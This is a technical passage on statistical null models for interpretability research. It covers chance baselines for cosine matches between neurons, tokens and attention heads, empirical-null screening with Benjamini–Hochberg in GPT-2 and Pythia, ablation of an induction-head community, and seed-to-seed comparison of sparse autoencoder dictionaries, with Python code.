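**Other weight vectors.** The simplest baseline for a neuron is the rest of its layer. This requires only the neuron's rank among its peers, with no assumed distribution. The rank shows whether the neuron is unusual, but not whether training aligned it. If every neuron in a layer matched a token perfectly, none would stand out. The smallest possible p-value is also about 1 in 3,000 for a GPT-2 small layer, which is too coarse for a large screen. Fitting an empirical null to the bulk of the scores is one way to get smaller p-values.

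Shuffling the coordinates within a weight vector keeps its values but moves them to new positions, which removes any tendency to favor the coordinates that dominate the vocabulary. For this purpose, the shuffle is close to the isotropic null.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, give a good example of a baseline built from comparable cases. They add an invented token to a model and test whether the internal state it causes is far from those caused by about 1,040 ordinary prompts. Nearly any point looks isolated in a high-dimensional space, so they repeat the measurement with each ordinary prompt in the token's place. In their Qwen model, after fine-tuning, the new token's state was 7.9 times as far from its nearest neighbor as is typical, while that ratio was 1.7 or less for 95% of ordinary prompts.

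Another chance baseline comes from running the same analysis on freshly initialized weights, which keeps the architecture, the vocabulary and any quirks of the code the same. For plain cosines, this adds little to the isotropic null because random initial weights are close to isotropic. It is more useful when the statistic has no known distribution. Like the isotropic null, it cannot distinguish a general tendency for vectors to point the same way from a specific match between two of them, because training produces both. Retraining from a new seed is a different control that belongs with the comparison of learned dictionaries.

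**Data-weighted Monte Carlo.** A model doesn't use all directions equally, and two heads may overlap mainly in directions that its activations hardly enter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* accounts for this by stretching each head's matrix along the main axes of the activations before comparing heads. Without stretching, the chance level is 128/(768 + 128 + 1) = 0.1427, or about 0.14, and a simulation of 1,000 random pairs gave the same figure. The paper finds no exact formula for the stretched case, so it applies the same stretching to random matrices and uses their average similarity as the baseline.

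The paper's approximation does extend to this case, at least for what the heads read. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activations along their main axes, the baseline is roughly

128 / (r + 128 + 1), where r = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The formula returns 0.1427 when all 768 variances are equal (r = 768), and 0.56 when the variance is spread equally over only 100 axes. In the second case, two unrelated heads would look strongly similar, so a weighted similarity should be compared with a weighted baseline.

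Africa and Holmes also measure the cosine between their new token's input vector and its nearest token in the vocabulary, using the nearest-neighbor cosines of a sample of 5,000 ordinary tokens as the baseline. In Gemma, the trained vectors were further from their nearest token than 66–78% of the sampled tokens were from theirs. In OLMo, the trained vectors had cosines of 0.75 to 0.80 with "thing", closer than 94–98% of the sampled tokens were to any neighbor.

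An alignment can be far above chance because of where a vector started. No chance model would produce a cosine of 0.75 in a space with that many dimensions, but training didn't create this alignment. The vectors began as copies of the vector for "thing" and, in OLMo, never moved far.

This baseline is very strict for neurons because many tokens have near-duplicates, such as the same word with a capital letter, and so have high nearest-neighbor cosines. In GPT-2 small, a neuron whose best match has a cosine of 0.30 could fall well below those values and still be far above what any random direction would give.

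### Why an effective dimension can mislead

The quantity r is a kind of effective dimension, the number of equally used directions that would give the same overall spread. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes anisotropy similarly, as a concentration along a few directions that lowers the dimension of the space in practice. Replacing d with an effective dimension like r in the threshold formula may not give the right threshold.

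Replacing d with r works for averages. If two independent sets of vectors have the same covariance and no common mean, the variance of the cosines between them is about 1/r, compared with 1/d for random vectors. But a best match depends on roughly the most extreme pair in a million, and vectors with the same overall spread can have very different extremes.

The error can make the threshold too high or too low. Suppose every neuron and every token has a cosine of 0.316 or −0.316 with one direction, with random signs, and is otherwise random in 768 dimensions. The cosines between neurons and tokens then have a standard deviation of 0.105, which implies an effective dimension of about 90 and a threshold of 0.49. The true 95th percentile of the best match is about 0.25, so the threshold based on effective dimension would reject every real match between 0.25 and 0.49.

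Suppose that 2% of neurons and 2% of tokens have a cosine of 0.7 with the same direction, and that everything else is random. Only one neuron-token pair in 2,500 is affected, so the effective dimension is still 715 and the threshold is still 0.18. But each affected neuron has a cosine near 0.49 with about a thousand tokens. In GPT-2 small, more than 700 neurons would have extremely small p-values without matching any specific token.

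An effective dimension is a fair description of a set of vectors, but thresholds should come from simulated searches of the real vocabulary. For GPT-2's tokens, Luisto's standard deviation of 0.054 for pair cosines corresponds to about 350 dimensions, and so to a threshold of 0.26. But part of that spread comes from tokens leaning toward the mean by different amounts, and the far tail consists of related words. Random vectors in a smaller space would not reproduce either effect.

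### Which null for which question

When comparing one write vector with a vocabulary, a reasonable default is to center the unembedding vectors, apply the isotropic threshold with N = V, and check the neuron's average cosine. If that average is far from zero, or the same few tokens have the highest cosines across the layer, the matched Gaussian and the neuron's rank among the other neurons in the layer are more informative.

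| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | The token vectors | Could a random direction match this well? | Counts a shared lean as a match |
| Rotation | Cosines within each set | Are the two sets related at all? | Counts a shared lean as a match |
| Rotation around the tokens' mean | The above, plus each neuron's lean toward the mean | Is there a match beyond the common direction? | Misses leans along other directions |
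| Gaussian with matched covariance | The tokens and the layer's overall spread | Is the match specific to this neuron? | Absorbs alignments that many neurons share |
| Other neurons in the layer | Everything about the layer | Is this neuron unusual? | Hides alignments that are common |
| Shuffled coordinates | The weight vector's values | Does the order of the coordinates matter? | Destroys a lean toward dominant coordinates |
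| Untrained model | Architecture, vocabulary and code | Did training produce this? | Cannot separate a lean from a match |
| Data-weighted Monte Carlo | The spread of the activations | Do two components overlap where the model is active? | Depends on the text used |
| Token nearest neighbors | The vocabulary's own clusters | Is this vector as close to a token as tokens are to each other? | Far too strict as a test of chance |

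## Screening every pair of components in a model

Screening a whole model takes more than counting the candidates correctly. Wang's communication map covers seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It uses only the weights to score every pair in which one component writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion, nearly all of them pairs of neurons. The isotropic null works well as a filter for neurons, but for attention heads about half of all pairs pass it.

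### Counting neuron pairs

A neuron can directly influence a neuron in a later layer if its write vector lines up with the later neuron's read vector. GPT-2 small has 622,854,144 pairs of neurons in different layers. If the directions were random, the largest absolute cosine across all these pairs would have a median of 0.217 and a 95th percentile of 0.231. The largest in the trained model is 0.89.

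That maximum rules out chance, but it describes only one pair. Wang also counted the pairs beyond each of several thresholds and compared each count with the number expected by chance.

| Absolute cosine above | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

About one pair in 4,400 is strongly aligned, with a cosine above 0.20. A threshold of 0.231 keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%, meaning that random weights would produce one or more pairs above it 5% of the time. Nearly 79,000 pairs exceed this threshold. Lowering it to 0.15 admits 511,605 pairs, more than six times as many, of which about 18,000, or 3.5%, would be due to chance. A researcher who can accept that false discovery rate can use the lower threshold.

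As in a vocabulary search, the expected count is the same whether or not the pairs are independent. With 13.8 pairs expected by chance, the probability of getting 140,927 or more by chance is at most 13.8/140,927, or about 1 in 10,000.

A large count can come from many neurons sharing one direction, even if training didn't match them one by one. Suppose 375 write vectors in early layers and 375 read vectors in later layers all had a cosine of 0.55 with one shared direction. The cosine between each write vector and each read vector would then be about 0.30, and this group would produce about 140,000 pairs above 0.20. Counting the distinct neurons in the strong pairs would help to distinguish a few large groups from many separate connections.

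Wang calls a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 a "wire". GPT-2 small has 2,066 wires, GPT-2 Large has 6,001 and Pythia-6.9B has 1,837. These counts are hard to compare because 0.5 is about 14 standard deviations from zero in GPT-2 small but 32 in the wider Pythia-6.9B, which also has over 200 times as many neuron pairs.

On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The wires therefore connect neurons that are active together. But the correlation doesn't show that the first neuron drives the second, since both could be responding to the same feature of the text.

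### The sign that an absolute cosine hides

The map's scores are never negative, so its wires include pairs in which the first neuron pushes the second toward activating and pairs in which it pushes the second away from activating. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) found that the sign can matter a great deal for a neuron's own read and write vectors, a kind of pair the map leaves out.

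One study trained a 405-million-parameter model three times and took the dot product of each neuron's write vector with the direction it responds to on real inputs. The dot product was negative for 83.2% of neurons, and for 98.5% of the 16 strongest in each layer. In an untrained model, it is negative for half of the neurons. Most neurons in the trained model therefore write against the direction that activates them, which a table of absolute cosines would not show.

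Oh and colleagues also used a null model that suits this case better than random directions. They kept all of a layer's read and write vectors but shuffled which write vector belonged to which read vector. Shuffling preserves any direction the two sets share, so a shared direction can't by itself make the real pairing score higher than the shuffled ones. In every trained model, the real pairing scored higher than every shuffled pairing they sampled, while in the untrained models it scored within the shuffled range. The method needs a natural one-to-one pairing, which neurons in different layers don't have.

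### A coupling coefficient for attention heads

An attention head reads the stream in three ways, to form a query, a key and a value. The query describes the information sought at the current position, the key describes the information available at each position, and the value is the information the head moves. An earlier head can affect any of the three, so each pair of heads gets three scores. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs with one head in an earlier layer than the other, so there are 28,512 scores.

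Heads read and write through matrices instead of single vectors. If R is the later head's read matrix and W the earlier head's write matrix, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, R and W are single vectors and C is their absolute cosine.

For heads, C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. Any matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Let pₖ be the share of the reader's total squared strength in its k-th direction, and qₗ the writer's share in its l-th direction. Then

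C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ,

where θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a reader has 80% of its squared strength in one direction and 20% in another, and a writer uses a single direction. If the writer has a cosine of 0.6 with the reader's stronger direction and 0 with the weaker one, C² is 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.288 and C is 0.54. If we swap the two cosines, C falls to 0.27.

The same formula gives the chance level. Under the rotation null, which randomly rotates one head's directions relative to the other's, each squared cosine averages 1/d. The weights pₖqₗ sum to one and don't change when the directions rotate, so the average of C² is exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. At d = 768, this gives a typical C of about 0.036, the same as for a pair of neurons.

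The spread around that average does depend on the singular values. Wang's exact formula for the variance of C² is

2 / ((d−1)(d+2)) · (Σpₖ² − 1/d) · (Σqₗ² − 1/d).

If a writer used all 768 directions equally, Σqₗ² would be 1/768 and the variance of C² would be zero, because rotating the writer would change nothing. For two neurons, C² depends on a single angle, and its standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean. For two heads that each used 64 directions equally, C² would average over 4,096 squared cosines, and its standard deviation would be 2% of its mean.

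The spread is so small that C² for two such heads is two standard deviations above chance when it exceeds 1/d by only 4%. Real heads use some directions more than others, which widens the spread slightly. For one pair that Wang examined, head 7 of layer 4 and head 10 of layer 8, the standard deviation is about 2.8% of the mean. The trained pair's C² is 15.7 standard deviations above chance, but its C is only about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for random heads.

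### Most trained heads are far from chance

Wang counted the pairs at least two standard deviations above or below 1/d.

| Model | Keys: above / below | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-160m, step 0 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% |
| Pythia-160m, step 1,000 | 61% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 15% / 7% |
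| Pythia-160m, step 4,000 | 48% / 17% | 66% / 8% | 22% / 45% |
| Pythia-160m, step 143,000 (final) | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B, trained | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

The untrained models are a check on the method. They match the rotation null almost exactly, since a normal distribution has 2.3% of its values beyond two standard deviations on each side. The check can also catch data errors. The public files labeled step 0 of Pythia-2.8B gave the same results as the finished model to every digit because they contain the finished weights.

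In the trained models, 70–89% of scores are more than two standard deviations from chance. Strong coupling appears within the first thousand steps of training, while most of the pairs that score below chance appear later.

A C² below 1/d means that the later head reads from directions that the earlier one mostly doesn't write to. The score can't reveal this for a pair of neurons, because its lowest possible value, at a cosine of zero, is only 0.7 standard deviations below the mean. For the pair of heads examined above, the score could fall as far as 36 standard deviations below the mean.

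Wang calls these pairs "avoidant" and interprets them as active suppression, though why they are most common for values is an open question. Pairs can also fall below chance without any suppression specific to those two heads. If early heads wrote mostly to one half of the stream's dimensions and later heads read mostly from the other half, every pair of an early and a later head would be below chance. The map has some patterns of this kind. For example, the heads of layer 0 in GPT-2 small are mostly below chance with those of layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly with those of layers 10 and 11.

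The main difficulty with screening heads is that so many scores are significantly above chance. In GPT-2 small, 47% are, averaged over keys, queries and values, or about 13,400 connections among 144 heads. Correcting for multiple comparisons hardly helps, because roughly half of those scores are more than 15 standard deviations above chance. Finding the exceptional pairs therefore requires a different standard.

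### Fitting the null to the scores

In *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004), written when genetics had begun to produce thousands of tests at a time, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed fitting a curve to the middle of the distribution of results and using it as the standard for comparison. He called this curve the empirical null. If most cases in a large study are uninteresting, the middle of the distribution shows what uninteresting cases look like.

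One example is a study of whether six HIV drugs cause mutations at 74 sites in the virus, which gives 444 test scores. In theory, scores for drugs with no effect should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the central peak had mean −0.35 and standard deviation 1.20. Efron's threshold was passed by 53 cases under the theoretical null and 35 under the empirical null.

Wang applies the idea separately to each type of connection at each distance between layers. For example, all the scores for keys in heads three layers apart form one group. Heads that are close together tend to share more directions, so a single null for all distances would favor some distances over others. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) similarly recommends subtracting a local median and dividing by a local measure of spread when cases aren't directly comparable.

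Within each group, the center is the median. The spread is based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. Each score's robust z is then

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 · MAD).

Suppose a group has ten scores: 0.035, 0.037, 0.038, 0.041, 0.043, 0.044, 0.047, 0.063, 0.064 and 0.075. The median is 0.0435 and the MAD is 0.006, so the robust standard deviation is 0.0089. The top score has a z of 0.0315/0.0089 = 3.54.

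The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here because the three high scores raise the mean to 0.0487 and the standard deviation to 0.0137, which lowers the top score's z to 1.92. Wang had the same problem with the ordinary formulas on GPT-2 small. The strongest pairs inflated the standard deviation by up to five times, and 61% of the selected connections were no longer selected.

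### Choosing a cutoff with Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, uses these z values to select pairs while controlling the false discovery rate. For m pairs and a target rate q, it has four steps.

1. Convert each z into a p-value, the probability that a normal variable would be at least that high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the k-th smallest with the limit kq/m.
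4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and select the first k pairs.

With ten pairs and q = 0.05, the limits rise in steps of 0.005.

| k | Score | Robust z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 3.54 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 2.30 | 0.0106 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 2.19 | 0.0142 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.39 | 0.347 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.06 | 0.478 | 0.025 |
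| 6 | 0.043 | −0.06 | 0.522 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | −0.28 | 0.611 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.038 | −0.62 | 0.732 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.037 | −0.73 | 0.768 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.035 | −0.96 | 0.830 | 0.050 |

The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 3, so the procedure selects the top three pairs, including the second, even though its p-value of 0.0106 is above its own limit. A family-wise correction would require p ≤ 0.005 for every pair and select only the first.

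The limits come from estimating the share of false positives. If all ten pairs were ordinary, an average of about 10 × 0.0142 = 0.14 pairs would have a p-value of 0.0142 or less. Three pairs do, so the expected share of false positives among them is about 0.14/3, or 4.7%, just under the 5% target.

The function below carries out both stages for one type of connection.

```python
import numpy as np
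from scipy.stats import norm

def select_pairs(C, group, q=0.05):
    # C: coupling scores   group: layer distance of each pair
    p = np.empty(len(C))
    for g in np.unique(group):
        i = group == g
        med = np.median(C[i])
        mad = np.median(abs(C[i] - med))
        p[i] = norm.sf((C[i] - med) / (1.4826 * mad))
    order = np.argsort(p)
    passed = p[order] <= q * np.arange(1, len(p) + 1) / len(p)
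    k = passed.nonzero()[0].max() + 1 if passed.any() else 0
    return order[:k]
```

In GPT-2 small, this method selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate connections, or 3.7%. With the spread estimated from the interquartile range instead of the MAD, it selects 987, all but one of which are among the 1,051.

At least one of the three scores passes for 12.5% of head pairs eleven layers apart, compared with 6.4% of pairs in adjacent layers. Each distance has its own baseline, so the higher rate means that more of the distant pairs stand out from others at the same distance, not that distant heads are more strongly coupled.

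### What each standard leaves out

The rotation null is better for testing whether training aligned two heads. Its baseline is fixed before anyone looks at the scores, so results are comparable across models and training steps, and it can detect widespread alignment. Its weakness is that almost every pair passes the test.

The empirical null is better for finding a short list of unusual pairs to study, but it hides widespread alignment, as does ranking a neuron against the rest of its layer. If training doubled the coupling of every pair in a group, the median and the MAD would double too, and the method would select no additional pairs.

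Efron's main reason for widening the null also applies only partly to weights. In the HIV study, unrecorded differences between patients could spread out the scores of drugs that had no effect. Efron argued that if such effects would change when the study was repeated, they are noise and the empirical null is correct, but that if they would recur, the theoretical null is reasonable. Weights have no measurement noise, so widespread coupling is a real property of the network. Testing whether it would recur requires retraining the model from a different random seed.

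The method also depends on real effects being rare. Efron assumed that they make up no more than 10% of cases. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, showed that some such limit is unavoidable. When the number of real effects among n tests is much larger than n/ln n, no procedure that estimates the null from the data can both control false discoveries and find as many real effects as a procedure given the true null. For the 9,504 scores of one type in GPT-2 small, n/ln n is about 1,040, or 11%. The method is probably safe if only the selected 3.7% are real effects, but it is far outside the safe range if all of the 47% above the rotation null count.

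Even a modest share of real effects shifts the estimates. If 10% of scores are real effects and all of them are high, the overall median is at the 56th percentile of the ordinary scores, about 0.14 standard deviations too high. Efron considered this kind of bias serious enough that he located the peak of the distribution instead of using the median. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that a seemingly negligible error in the null can greatly change the results. The normal shape of the null is also an assumption, and *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) replaces it with the weaker assumption of symmetry.

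The empirical null fails for the embedding matrix because nearly every component reads from it. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the share of neurons that read from it more strongly than chance exceeds the share that read from it less strongly than chance by 88 percentage points. The median neuron therefore reflects a real effect, and a null centered on it would hide the pattern. For the embedding, Wang returns to random rotations and reports the size of each effect without selecting connections. For heads as well, reporting C² as a multiple of 1/d next to the robust z would show both alignment shared by most pairs and pairs that stand out from the rest.

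### Do the scores find known connections?

Researchers had already traced some of GPT-2 small's connections by experiment, so any score based on weights can be tested against those connections. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed the same coefficient for heads known to work together and found that it was not reliably higher than for random heads.

Averaging over so many directions may explain this. If two heads each use 64 directions equally and share exactly one of them, C² rises by only about 16%, which is about eight standard deviations above chance. The median GPT-2 small pair in the above-chance group is at least 15 standard deviations above chance, so two heads could have a perfectly aligned channel that no other head uses and still not stand out.

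Merullo and colleagues got much clearer results by splitting each head into directions. In one case, a single direction of an earlier head was coupled to the later head five standard deviations more strongly than the average for the earlier head's directions. The highest of 64 normally distributed scores is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the strongest direction doesn't by itself explain the result. Removing the strongest direction usually weakened the signal between the heads, by 7–14%.

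Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the coupling coefficient gives too much weight to directions with large singular values. Their own measure weights all 64 directions equally. When they used both measures to find heads from a known circuit in GPT-2 small, their measure had an average precision-recall score of 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the coefficient, where 1 is perfect. They also found that the coefficient is often high for heads many layers apart.

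The map does recover one well-known circuit. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token and copying the token that followed it. They depend on another head that records the previous token at each position. In GPT-2 small, that head has the highest coupling with the keys of each of the five main induction heads.

Wang then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the graph of selected connections into five communities. All five induction heads fell into the same community of 30 heads. If heads were assigned to communities of these sizes at random, that would happen about once in 440 tries.

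### Removing a community of heads

To test whether the community matters, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them. Random tokens can't be predicted until they repeat, so the model's improvement from the first half to the second measures copying. Wang then replaced the output of all 30 heads in the community with its average, which removes any information about the current text. This removed 94.7% of the improvement. Doing the same to five random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9% and a maximum of 4.9%.

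Removing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, and removing the other 25 destroyed 72.9%. The community therefore includes heads that support copying but that a search for individual induction heads missed.

With five control sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so the evidence is the size of the difference, not its statistical significance. Five sets also give a poor estimate of how much controls vary. Wang found that removing 24 of the community's less important heads eliminated 13.5% of the improvement, while removing one of the five matched random sets eliminated 36.1%. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used 250 random sets for some of its tests, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.004. The choice of control also mattered for one group of heads in that study, which beat every random set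 matched for both layer and attention to images but not every set matched for layer alone.

The result is similar in some other models but not all. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the community destroyed 93.4% of the improvement, compared with 2.0% for the controls. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1%, so the experiment provides no evidence about the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and the layer-matched controls had to include half of the community. Removing the same number of heads from outside the community destroyed 2.9%, compared with 97.1% for the community.

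These experiments are stronger evidence for the community as a whole than for the individual connections or the method that selected them. To test the empirical null directly, one could build communities from connections chosen in other ways, such as the 1,051 pairs furthest above the rotation null, and compare the effects of removing each community.

The scores between neurons and heads also have some support. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their coupling with the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 destroyed less than 1% of the improvement, but removing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. The ranking is therefore informative about a large group of neurons, although no small set of top-ranked neurons is essential for copying.

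## Comparing two learned dictionaries of features

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns may depend on its random initialization. To check this, researchers train a second SAE on the same activations, with a different random seed or dictionary size, and look for each decoder direction's nearest neighbor in the second dictionary. They take a close match as evidence that the feature comes from the model and not from one SAE training run. This search has the same weakness as a search for the nearest token, because even a random dictionary contains a nearest neighbor.

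### Two ways to match features

The simplest score is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). It takes each direction in one dictionary, finds its largest cosine with any direction in the other, and averages the results. Several directions can share the same nearest neighbor. The Hungarian algorithm instead gives every direction its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose two small dictionaries have these cosines:

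| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Both a₁ and a₂ are nearest to b₁, so the MMCS is (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875. Starting from the second dictionary gives 0.85, because b₁ and b₂ are both nearest to a₁. The best one-to-one pairing matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for an average of 0.825.

One-to-one matching can never score higher than MMCS, because some directions must be paired with something other than their nearest neighbor. The same is true of random dictionaries, so the two scores need different chance levels. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) reports on SAEs with 512 directions in 128 dimensions, trained on networks that solve differential equations. Their one-to-one scores between seeds were 0.265 to 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries. The chance level for MMCS at this size is about 0.265, so using it as the baseline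 would make the lowest of these scores look like chance. Against the correct baseline of 0.255, all of them are slightly above chance.

The chance level for mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average best match of a random direction, which can be calculated by integrating the exact distribution. One-to-one matching has no comparably simple formula, but randomly rotating one dictionary and repeating the matching gives a baseline.

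```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.integrate import quad
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment
from scipy.stats import ortho_group, t

def chance_mmcs(d, N, signed=True):      # N: size of the dictionary searched
    def exceeds(c):
        tail = t.sf(c * np.sqrt((d - 1) / (1 - c * c)), d - 1)
        return 1 - (1 - (tail if signed else 2 * tail)) ** N
    return quad(exceeds, 0, 1)[0]

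def one_to_one(A, B):                    # rows scaled to length one
    S = A @ B.T
    return S[linear_sum_assignment(S, maximize=True)].mean()

def one_to_one_baseline(A, B, seed=0):
    return one_to_one(A, B @ ortho_group.rvs(B.shape[1], random_state=seed))
```

The chance MMCS also depends on whether opposite directions count as matches. With 512 directions in 128 dimensions, counting them raises it from 0.265 to 0.283, a bigger change than the excess over chance that Patil and colleagues found. For SAEs, it is usually better not to count them, because SAE activations are normally nonnegative and opposite directions have opposite effects.

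Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use one-to-one matching with absolute cosines and argue that researchers should report this score routinely. They reach 0.80 on language-model activations with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each input. One of their synthetic tests, with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, shows why the score needs a baseline. The learned dictionary scores 0.97 with a TopK SAE and 0.63 with a standard one. In 8 dimensions, a random direction's best absolute match among 16 others has a median of 0.68, and one-to-one matching lowers the average only a little. A random dictionary would therefore score about 0.63 too.

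The baseline must also include the matching step. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports an average decoder cosine of 0.735 between seeds and a "random null" of 0.029. The null uses randomly drawn candidates, while the real comparison uses candidates selected by decoder similarity, so the ratio of 25 between the two figures exaggerates the agreement. With 512 directions in 128 dimensions, for example, the correct baseline would be nearer 0.27 and the ratio below 3.

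Another solution is to choose the pairs by one measure and score them by another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches features by decoder cosine, then repeats the comparison with pairs chosen by how strongly the features respond to 50,000 images, and its ranking of methods stays the same. If unrelated features were paired by their responses alone, their decoder cosines would average about zero, because the pairs would not have been chosen for a large cosine.

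### A peak made of chance matches

An early LessWrong post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared dictionaries of 1,024 and 8,192 features from the 128-dimensional activations of a very small language model. The best-match cosines formed two groups, with one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. Replacing both dictionaries with random vectors left the part of the distribution below 0.5 looking almost identical.

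The exact law predicts the lower peak. For a random direction and 8,192 random candidates in 128 dimensions, the median signed best match is 0.325, and 90% of best matches lie between 0.294 and 0.374. The comparison with random dictionaries was precise enough to distinguish this baseline from one with 16,384 candidates, where the median would rise only to 0.339. The learned features were much closer to the baseline for 8,192.

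A feature in the lower group is unrelated to everything in the other dictionary. The post lists three possible explanations. The feature may be dead (it never activates), and its direction may then still be close to its random starting point. It may be fitting noise, or it may be a real feature that the larger dictionary missed.

Dictionary size also affects how many features match. More than 90% of the features in a 256-feature dictionary were in the upper group, compared with less than 25% in a 4,096-feature dictionary. The number of matching features still grew with dictionary size, so a dictionary with a lower percentage of matches can contain more reproducible features.

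### Agreement develops later than reconstruction

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the chance level of mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. The result agrees with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03% for widths from 128 to 1,024. The common shortcut formula would be too imprecise to detect a small excess over chance.

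Liu then compared SAEs from different seeds on a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20, but by then the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. With TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and leveled off at an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times random. Stopping training when the loss leveled off would therefore have produced a dictionary that reconstructed activations well but whose directions another seed would not reproduce.

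*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay when compute limits training. Reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raises this similarity, but agreement between the features' activations lags behind. The study uses a separate random baseline for each score and treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. With five seeds, for example, each seed appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual run can affect all four.

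Agreement above chance can also come from the training procedure. Many SAE recipes periodically replace dead features with new directions, a step called resampling. In Liu's experiment, resampling raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics, not learned structure. The spike may occur because resampling often copies new directions from poorly reconstructed inputs, and two SAEs trained on the same data may copy similar ones.

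Features in two dictionaries can also match because both dictionaries started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned that all the SAEs in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection shared a seed. They think this probably explains why an earlier study could match features so well across neighboring layers. The random-dictionary null assumes independent starting points, so it can't distinguish agreement due to a shared seed from agreement due to learning.

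### What an average hides

Suppose a fraction f of the features have an exact counterpart in the other dictionary and the rest have only chance matches. If c₀ is the chance level, then

MMCS = f + (1−f) · c₀.

Liu's MMCS of 0.73 is 2.44 times the random value, so the chance level c₀ is 0.299, which corresponds to a dictionary of about 2,048 features. Solving for f, the fraction of features that match perfectly if the rest match only at chance, gives 61%. The MMCS would also be 0.73 if every feature had a best match of 0.73. Only the distribution of individual best matches can distinguish these cases.

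Even a tiny fraction of matching features can make the difference between MMCS and chance statistically significant. At this size, the best match of a single random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.028, but the average over 2,048 directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.0006. Nine exact matches would raise MMCS by 0.003, or five standard deviations, even if the other 2,039 features were at chance. Thirteen exact matches could raise it 1.5% above chance, or about seven standard deviations. An MMCS "within 1.5% of chance" may therefore still reflect a small, real effect.

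Dividing MMCS by its chance level, c₀, creates another difficulty, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/c₀. The next table gives chance levels for signed searches in dictionaries of several sizes.

| Width d | Dictionary size | Chance MMCS | Ratio at an MMCS of 0.7 | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 0.265 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.299 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.328 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
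| 768 | 16,384 | 0.143 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.119 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.069 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

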